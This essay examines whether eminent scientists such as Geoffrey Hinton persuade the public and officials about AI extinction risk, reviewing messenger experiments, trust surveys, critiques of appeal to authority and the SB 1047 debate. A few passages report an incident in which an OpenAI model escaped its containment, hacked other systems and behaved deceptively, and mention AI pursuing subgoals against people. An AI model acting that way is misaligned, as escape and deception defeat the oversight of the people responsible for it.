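A few researchers have tested warnings about AI itself, but they either changed the text along with the messenger or used only one messenger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings: one each by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article that didn't mention extinction. The experts found Russell's the most plausible and convincing, as the advice would predict, but he may simply have written the best argument. No reading changed their beliefs by a statistically significant amount. However, only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could have reliably detected only a very large effect, of around 0.85.

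*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that an advocate changed minds at Harvard in March 2026. The advocate was Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, and the event was about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was measuring the effect of an event about his own book. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that advocates can't persuade newcomers. We don't know whether Hinton would have persuaded more of them,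 because there was no comparable event with him.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports mixed results for chief executives as messengers. In July and August 2026, the firm recorded how focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect".

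Engagious changed other parts of the script too, including an open admission that the risk sounds like science fiction, so its results don't establish that an incident persuades better than any messenger. It gives no scores or numbers of participants, and neither script used a scientist, so conservatives who were unmoved by Altman might still have listened to Hinton. Perhaps the most useful finding for a campaigner is that participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a campaign for those policies may not need to convince voters of the extinction risk.

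Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners to talk to the public about topics other than existential risk. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

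This method only ranks messages, so even the one ranked last can change minds. People may also misjudge what would move them to sign a petition. But if Trippenbach and colleagues are right, their finding also affects the choice of messenger. Hinton's work on neural networks is relevant to whether AI could escape human control, but much less relevant to how chatbots affect teenagers, where a child psychologist might be more convincing.

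### Trust in AI scientists

Picking the messenger the public trusts most in surveys seems at first like a shortcut for a campaigner. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked representative samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 American adults to rate scientists from 1 to 5. Higher scores are more favourable on every item, including the one about unintended consequences.

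| Item | AI scientists (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) | Scientists in general (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

Americans consider AI scientists nearly as competent as climate scientists but considerably less trustworthy, and another prize would do little to change that. Walter and colleagues attribute the low ratings largely to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences, and the ratings hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

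That belief could affect Hinton in two opposite ways. People asked about "AI scientists" probably think of those who build AI, and they may make an exception for one who left Google to warn about it. Or they may see him as one of the people who caused the problem. An average rating for the whole profession doesn't show which view people take.

Distrust of AI scientists is at least not very partisan. On the combined scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025, also found little partisan division over AI's risks. Among Republicans, Democrats and independents, between 84% and 87% of each group thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. But the parties differed in how far they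 trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, so a scientist who speaks about AI risk may give the issue a partisan association it had largely lacked. Both surveys predate September 2026, when President Trump called the issue a hoax, and the parties may have moved apart since.

Eom and colleagues also found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. Most people, then, already believe AI could do harm without a Nobel laureate persuading them, but that is a much weaker belief than thinking it could kill everyone.

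These surveys are limited as a way to choose a messenger because they measure how much people say they trust a type of source, not how much their beliefs change after hearing from it. Brodeur and colleagues measured both. Before the experiment, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47, and the other groups gave similar ratings. Yet the scientists' texts persuaded no better than the journalists'.

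One possible reason is that readers judged the figures for themselves, or assumed that a news article with such figures must rest on research. Another is that people who say they distrust "the media" make an exception for the article in front of them. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that campaigners are untrustworthy may still find a particular campaigner's argument convincing, which would help explain how ControlAI won the support of one in three of the politicians it briefed.

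A message can also change how much people trust the messenger. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change, and to answer the same questions at each level. In the control group of 847 people, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also added 0.15 points to people's opinion of the agreeing scientists' skill and 0.11 points to their suspicion that those scientists were biased. So a list of eminent signatories may make the signatories seem both more expert and more likely to be following one another.

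Belief fell for 54% of participants when agreement rose from 97% to 99%, but this is weaker evidence of a backlash than it sounds. A two-point rise should hardly change anyone's belief, so random variation in people's answers would by itself produce a fall in about half of cases. A paragraph on the long history of climate science raised belief by another 2.4 points, a more practical result for campaigners. Orchinik and colleagues attribute such gains to participants thinking more highly of the scientists' skill. A short explanation of why Hinton is worth listening to might help in the same way, though AI researchers are nowhere near 97% agreement on extinction risk.

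### Officials and lawmakers

The best evidence for the advice comes from an experiment on Canadian civil servants, which the political scientist Carey Doberstein describes in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. Policy staff in British Columbia's government read excerpts of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy, and rated how credible each was. For half of the staff, Doberstein switched the authors' names but kept the text the same.

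When Doberstein attributed an excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher credibility rating rose by nearly 300%, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 80%. Attributing an article by Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, lowered the odds by 68%. Overall, academics were rated most credible, think tanks second and advocacy groups last. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same advantage for academics in three more provinces.

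These effects are large, and the comparison is nearly the one needed to test the advice. But Doberstein measured how credible the staff found the research, not whether it changed their minds about the minimum wage. Brodeur's experiment suggests that finding research credible doesn't guarantee a change of mind. The replication also found that sources with a more ideological reputation did much worse, so an AI safety group with no clear place on the left or right might lose less credibility than the Fraser Institute did. The academics were ordinary university economists, so if their affiliation was enough, a campaigner may need a professor but not necessarily a famous one.

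*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports a large field experiment on elected politicians, although it varied the content and kept the same messenger. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Some emails gave expert information with a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only basic facts about the think tank. They counted who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. The stories raised engagement by 30% over the control emails, and expert information did no better than the stories.

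This design could directly measure how much an eminent name helps to get a legislator's attention. A scientist and an advocacy group would only have to agree on one email and each send it to half the offices. A click shows interest, but a legislator who clicks may still disagree with the email.

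## Answering the charge of appeal to authority

Even if Hinton's name persuades people, it may be a bad reason to change their minds. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this objection in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, Huang said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction was based on neither science nor research, and that a number doesn't become scientific just because a scientist gives it.

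Huang was describing an appeal to authority, which means treating a claim as established because an authority holds it, without asking whether that authority is a good guide to the subject. He is right that this is a mistake, but nobody can check everything personally, and it is sensible for a patient to believe a cardiologist about a heart valve. Someone who cites Hinton on AI risk has to show that he, too, is a good guide to the subject.

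### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Appeal to Expert Opinion*, set out what makes such an argument reasonable. It has two premises: a person is an expert in the field that a claim belongs to, and that person asserts the claim. The conclusion is that the claim is plausible. The argument is defeasible, meaning that it holds only until somebody finds a good reason for doubt. Walton lists six questions that may turn one up:

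1. Expertise: how credible is the person as an expert?
2. Field: does the claim fall within the person's own field?
3. Opinion: what exactly did the person say?
4. Trustworthiness: is the person honest and reliable?
5. Consistency: do other experts agree?
6. Evidence: what does the person base the claim on?

Asking one of these critical questions shifts the burden of proof back to whoever cited the expert, and the argument lapses until they answer. Walton (2007) notes that critical questions can rebut an argument or undercut it. A rebuttal gives reason to think the claim is false, while an undercutting objection shows only that the expert's word doesn't support it. Most complaints about citing Hinton undercut the argument, so they leave open whether AI is dangerous. His Nobel Prize is a good answer to the question about expertise but doesn't help much with the other five.

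### Three of Hinton's claims

Hinton has often said that nobody understands in detail how neural networks reach their answers. His word is good evidence for this because he helped develop the methods that train these networks, and researchers who reject his views on extinction seldom dispute the point. This lack of understanding is also easy to explain, because training adjusts billions of numbers automatically and no engineer decides what any one of them does. A researcher who examines the insides of current models every day would be an even better source.

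Hinton's word is weaker evidence for the 10% chance of extinction, and what he said has been misreported. In September 2026 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked him whether AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) quotes his answer: "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me." He added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. The same article paraphrases his answer as "over a 10% probability", which he didn't say. The ten-year timeframe came from the question, although 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he also told the programme the danger might now be ten years away or less, when he had once thought it was 30 to 50. A month later he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next few decades, a range he had called a "wild guess" in an earlier interview reported by Fortune.

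It is harder to say whether AI risk has any experts at all, a question that LibreTexts' *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* advises readers to ask about a subject. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting human extinction. Hinton's knowledge is relevant to part of such a forecast, such as whether AI could become more capable than people and what goals it might acquire, but the rest depends on how companies, governments and armies respond.

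His best-known failed forecast went wrong in a similar way. In 2016 he predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he now says he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031. AI did become good at reading scans, but The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* points out that radiologists are still in short supply and that Hinton admits he put too much weight on image analysis.

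Hinton replied to Huang that he isn't predicting anything. He wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, and he compared it to a car that nobody would get into if it had a 10% chance of rolling over. This is a fair defence, because the case for taking precautions needs only a probability that isn't tiny. But it also means an advocate can't justifiably multiply 10% by eight billion people and announce 800 million expected deaths, because the 10% was a figure of speech.

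Hinton gives a reason for the worry. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his argument that AI systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal people give them, and may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. A listener can examine that argument without knowing who made it.

His expertise helps least in judging which policy is right. On *Newsnight* he called again for global regulation and said that countries will eventually cooperate, because they all want to stop AI from replacing humanity. This is a claim about international relations, and a historian of arms control would be a better judge. LeCun has made the same complaint about Amodei, who he said "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He said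 that people should listen to economists instead. There is no equivalent group of experts on extinction, but there are lawyers, political scientists and former agency heads who know about regulation.

### Eminent scientists who disagree

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor whose early work on machine translation helped lead to today's language models, objects to using eminent scientists as messengers of AI risk. In an interview with VentureBeat soon after the 2023 extinction statement, Cho warned against "hero scientists" and complained that Hinton and Bengio are always at the top of such letters. Cho studied under Bengio and respects both men, but sees machine learning as the work of thousands of people and considers forecasts about its future partly subjective. Cho declines to talk much about AI risk, saying "my authority is not well-calibrated".

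An advocate can accept nearly all of this. It is a good reason to present Hinton as one informed person among many, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Cho also thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms and benefits. An advocate can't answer that complaint about priorities by citing Hinton's authority.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter that a blog reposted in December 2025, Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng says scenarios of AI "taking over" are based more on science fiction than on science, and looks for psychological and commercial reasons why knowledgeable people believe them. But explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that it is false. Hinton answers the charge of science fiction by saying that the AI escape and hacking of summer 2026 would have sounded like pure fantasy a few years earlier. Ng has also written in a newsletter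 that fears of extinction have lost their force, which would be hard to say of the weeks after Coxon resigned.

LeCun gives a technical reason for doubt. According to NYU's (2026) summary of a *New York Times* interview, he argued in January 2026 that the industry's reliance on large language models risks stalling progress towards real intelligence, and urged a shift to systems that understand the physical world. If he is right, the danger may be further off than Hinton thinks. But LeCun wants people to build those other systems, so his argument concerns the route to advanced AI more than its safety. On safety, LeCun makes a separate claim that engineers can design such systems to stay within fixed limits. Hinton doubts that anyone yet knows how to do this.

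Expert opinion is therefore not consistent enough for a campaigner to say that "the experts" fear extinction, or for a critic to say that they dismiss it.

### Money and motives

A more common objection is that the warnings are a sales pitch. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post as either a gaffe or "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Ng argues that large laboratories exaggerate the risks to get rules that favour them, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). OpenAI would indeed find expensive safety rules easier to follow than a small competitor would.

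This is a reasonable suspicion about a chief executive, and even a sincere one can attract it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's timid policy proposals make his warnings easy to dismiss as hype. The suspicion fits Hinton badly, because he gave up his job at Google to discuss safety freely. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying, "As long as I’m paid by Google, I can’t do that."

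University professors have no models to sell, but they do have interests. *Doom, Inc*, The Logic's investigation of the campaign (Brownell, 2023), reports that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, had supported Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Cho told Brownell that such money probably influences junior researchers. The critics have interests too. Huang sells the chips that AI companies need, and LeCun has founded a company to build an alternative to large language models. Dismissing everyone who has an interest would leave hardly anyone to consult about AI risk.

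Brownell also found that recruitment for the 2023 extinction statement was less spontaneous than it looked. The recruiting email named Hinton, Bengio and Amodei, and the Future of Life Institute and CAIS had both received money from Open Philanthropy, though the institute said it had received none since 2020. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher who had signed the pause letter, got the email and declined, feeling that "something was off". Brena worried more about jobs and personal data, and didn't know about the shared funder.

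This discredits any suggestion that hundreds of scientists reached the same view independently and happened to say so on the same day, but it doesn't show that any of them was insincere. Bengio told Brownell that he had no affiliation with either organisation, and Brena's refusal shows that people could say no. Nearly every joint letter needs someone to write it, pay staff and collect signatures, including letters the critics would support.

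### What a list of signatures leaves out

A list of signatures shows that some serious people hold a view, but not what share of their field agrees. Suppose 10,000 AI researchers were eminent enough to sign the 2023 statement, and only 5% of them agreed with it. The organisers could still have collected 500 signatures, more than the 350 or so they had on the day of release. They could also have collected only 350 if 90% had agreed.

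Organisers also choose whom to ask. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Brownell that Bengio had asked him to sign the pause letter and that he refused. He guessed that nobody approached him about the later statement because his position was already clear. Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, who signed the 2023 statement. CAIS could therefore count the textbook in its favour, but readers of the list would not learn about Sutton from it. Sceptics rarely produce a list of their own. Cho never signs petitions and thinks it would be ridiculous to write a letter declaring that a rogue AI is impossible.

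The proportion of a group that signed a statement is easier to calculate when the group is the staff of particular companies. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Dividing that number by the companies' total staff would give the proportion who signed. But employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the request, or may only have feared how their employer would react.

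Signatories also influence one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman points out that a follower who would repeat a leader's opinion whether it was true or false adds no evidence to the leader's. Suppose each of three experts is twice as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. A reader who thought the claim 10% likely should move to 47% if all three judged it independently, but only to 18% if two of them copied the third.

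Real scientists fall between judging independently and simply copying one another. Bengio has written that a book by Russell was a turning point in his awareness of the risk, so their two signatures are weaker evidence than two independent ones. But Bengio was able to judge Russell's arguments and could have rejected them, so his signature still adds some evidence.

### Surveys of AI experts

A survey can count the experts who disagree, if they reply. Field asked 111 AI experts for their opinions before giving them one of four readings. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Both figures are accurate, but a campaigner or an opponent who quoted only one of them would mislead readers.

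Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. The 85 or so who said researchers should be concerned were 8% of those invited, and nobody knows the views of the 979 who did not reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

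Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with the theory. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a version of this idea. Learning the argument might make more experts worry, or experts who already worry might be more likely to learn the vocabulary.

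The largest survey of this kind, by the research group AI Impacts, covered thousands of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Hinton's estimate is therefore not an outlier among AI researchers, though the typical researcher gives a lower one.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of expert and public opinion should make campaigners wary of telling people to trust AI experts in general. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts and 5,410 American adults, and found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. This result doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can expect AI to do good and still see a 10% chance of disaster. All three surveys predate the incidents and resignations of 2026,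 and experts may have changed their minds since.

### A governor with experts on both sides

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, had to decide whether to sign SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, and keep the ability to shut the models down. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun and Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that transformed computer vision.

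Goldman describes the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson has to choose between experts without the knowledge to assess their claims directly. He suggests five kinds of evidence that the layperson can use.

| Evidence | Supporters of SB 1047 | Opponents of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments, and replies to the other side | Companies had already promised safety tests, and a law would hold them to it | Governments should regulate harmful uses, and the bill would deter developers from sharing models |
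| Agreement of other experts | Many, including some AI company employees | Many, including some California academics |
| Credentials | Two Turing Awards and the standard AI textbook | One Turing Award, Google Brain and ImageNet |
| Interests | None worked for a company training large models | LeCun worked at Meta, Ng invested in AI start-ups and Li had just founded one |
| Track record | Early and right about neural networks (Hinton and Bengio), wrong about radiologists (Hinton) | Early and right about neural networks (LeCun) |

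The supporters' interests give less reason for distrust than the opponents' do, and the two sides are nearly even on the other criteria. Counting prizes would not have helped Newsom much. Goldman thinks a novice who cannot check the technical premises can still learn something from the arguments by watching which expert answers the other's objections and which avoids them.

Newsom vetoed the bill. He accepted that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill picked out models by cost and size, when a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. Pressure from the industry may also have influenced him, but his stated reason was how the bill was drafted. Hinton's authority could support the claim that the risk was real, which Newsom hadn't denied. Answering Newsom's objection required explaining why training cost was a good enough guide to danger.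 A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### What a famous name can justify

An eminent scientist's warning is reason enough to hear the scientist's argument. If several of the people who know most about neural networks say that AI might kill everyone, their reasons are worth an hour of a politician's time, even if the scientists are probably wrong.

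Testimony from eminent scientists justifies some change in belief, though names alone don't determine how much. Suppose a politician starts by thinking that extinction has a 1% chance, then gives a weight of 20% to Hinton's estimate of 10%, 20% to a sceptic's estimate of 0.01%, and 60% to the original view. Averaging the three probabilities gives 2.6%, because the sceptic's estimate barely lowers the average. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another standard method, gives about 0.6%, which is below the original 1%. Both methods have respectable defenders, so the politician can't tell from the two experts' numbers alone whether to worry more or less.

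After that, the advocate has to give reasons. Sutton told Brownell that he had looked for an argument behind the warnings and did "not see an argument". Another signature would not have changed his mind. Hinton's argument about subgoals can be stated in two sentences. A politician who has heard it can put it to LeCun, or to any adviser who thinks the fear is overblown, and judge whether the reply answers it.
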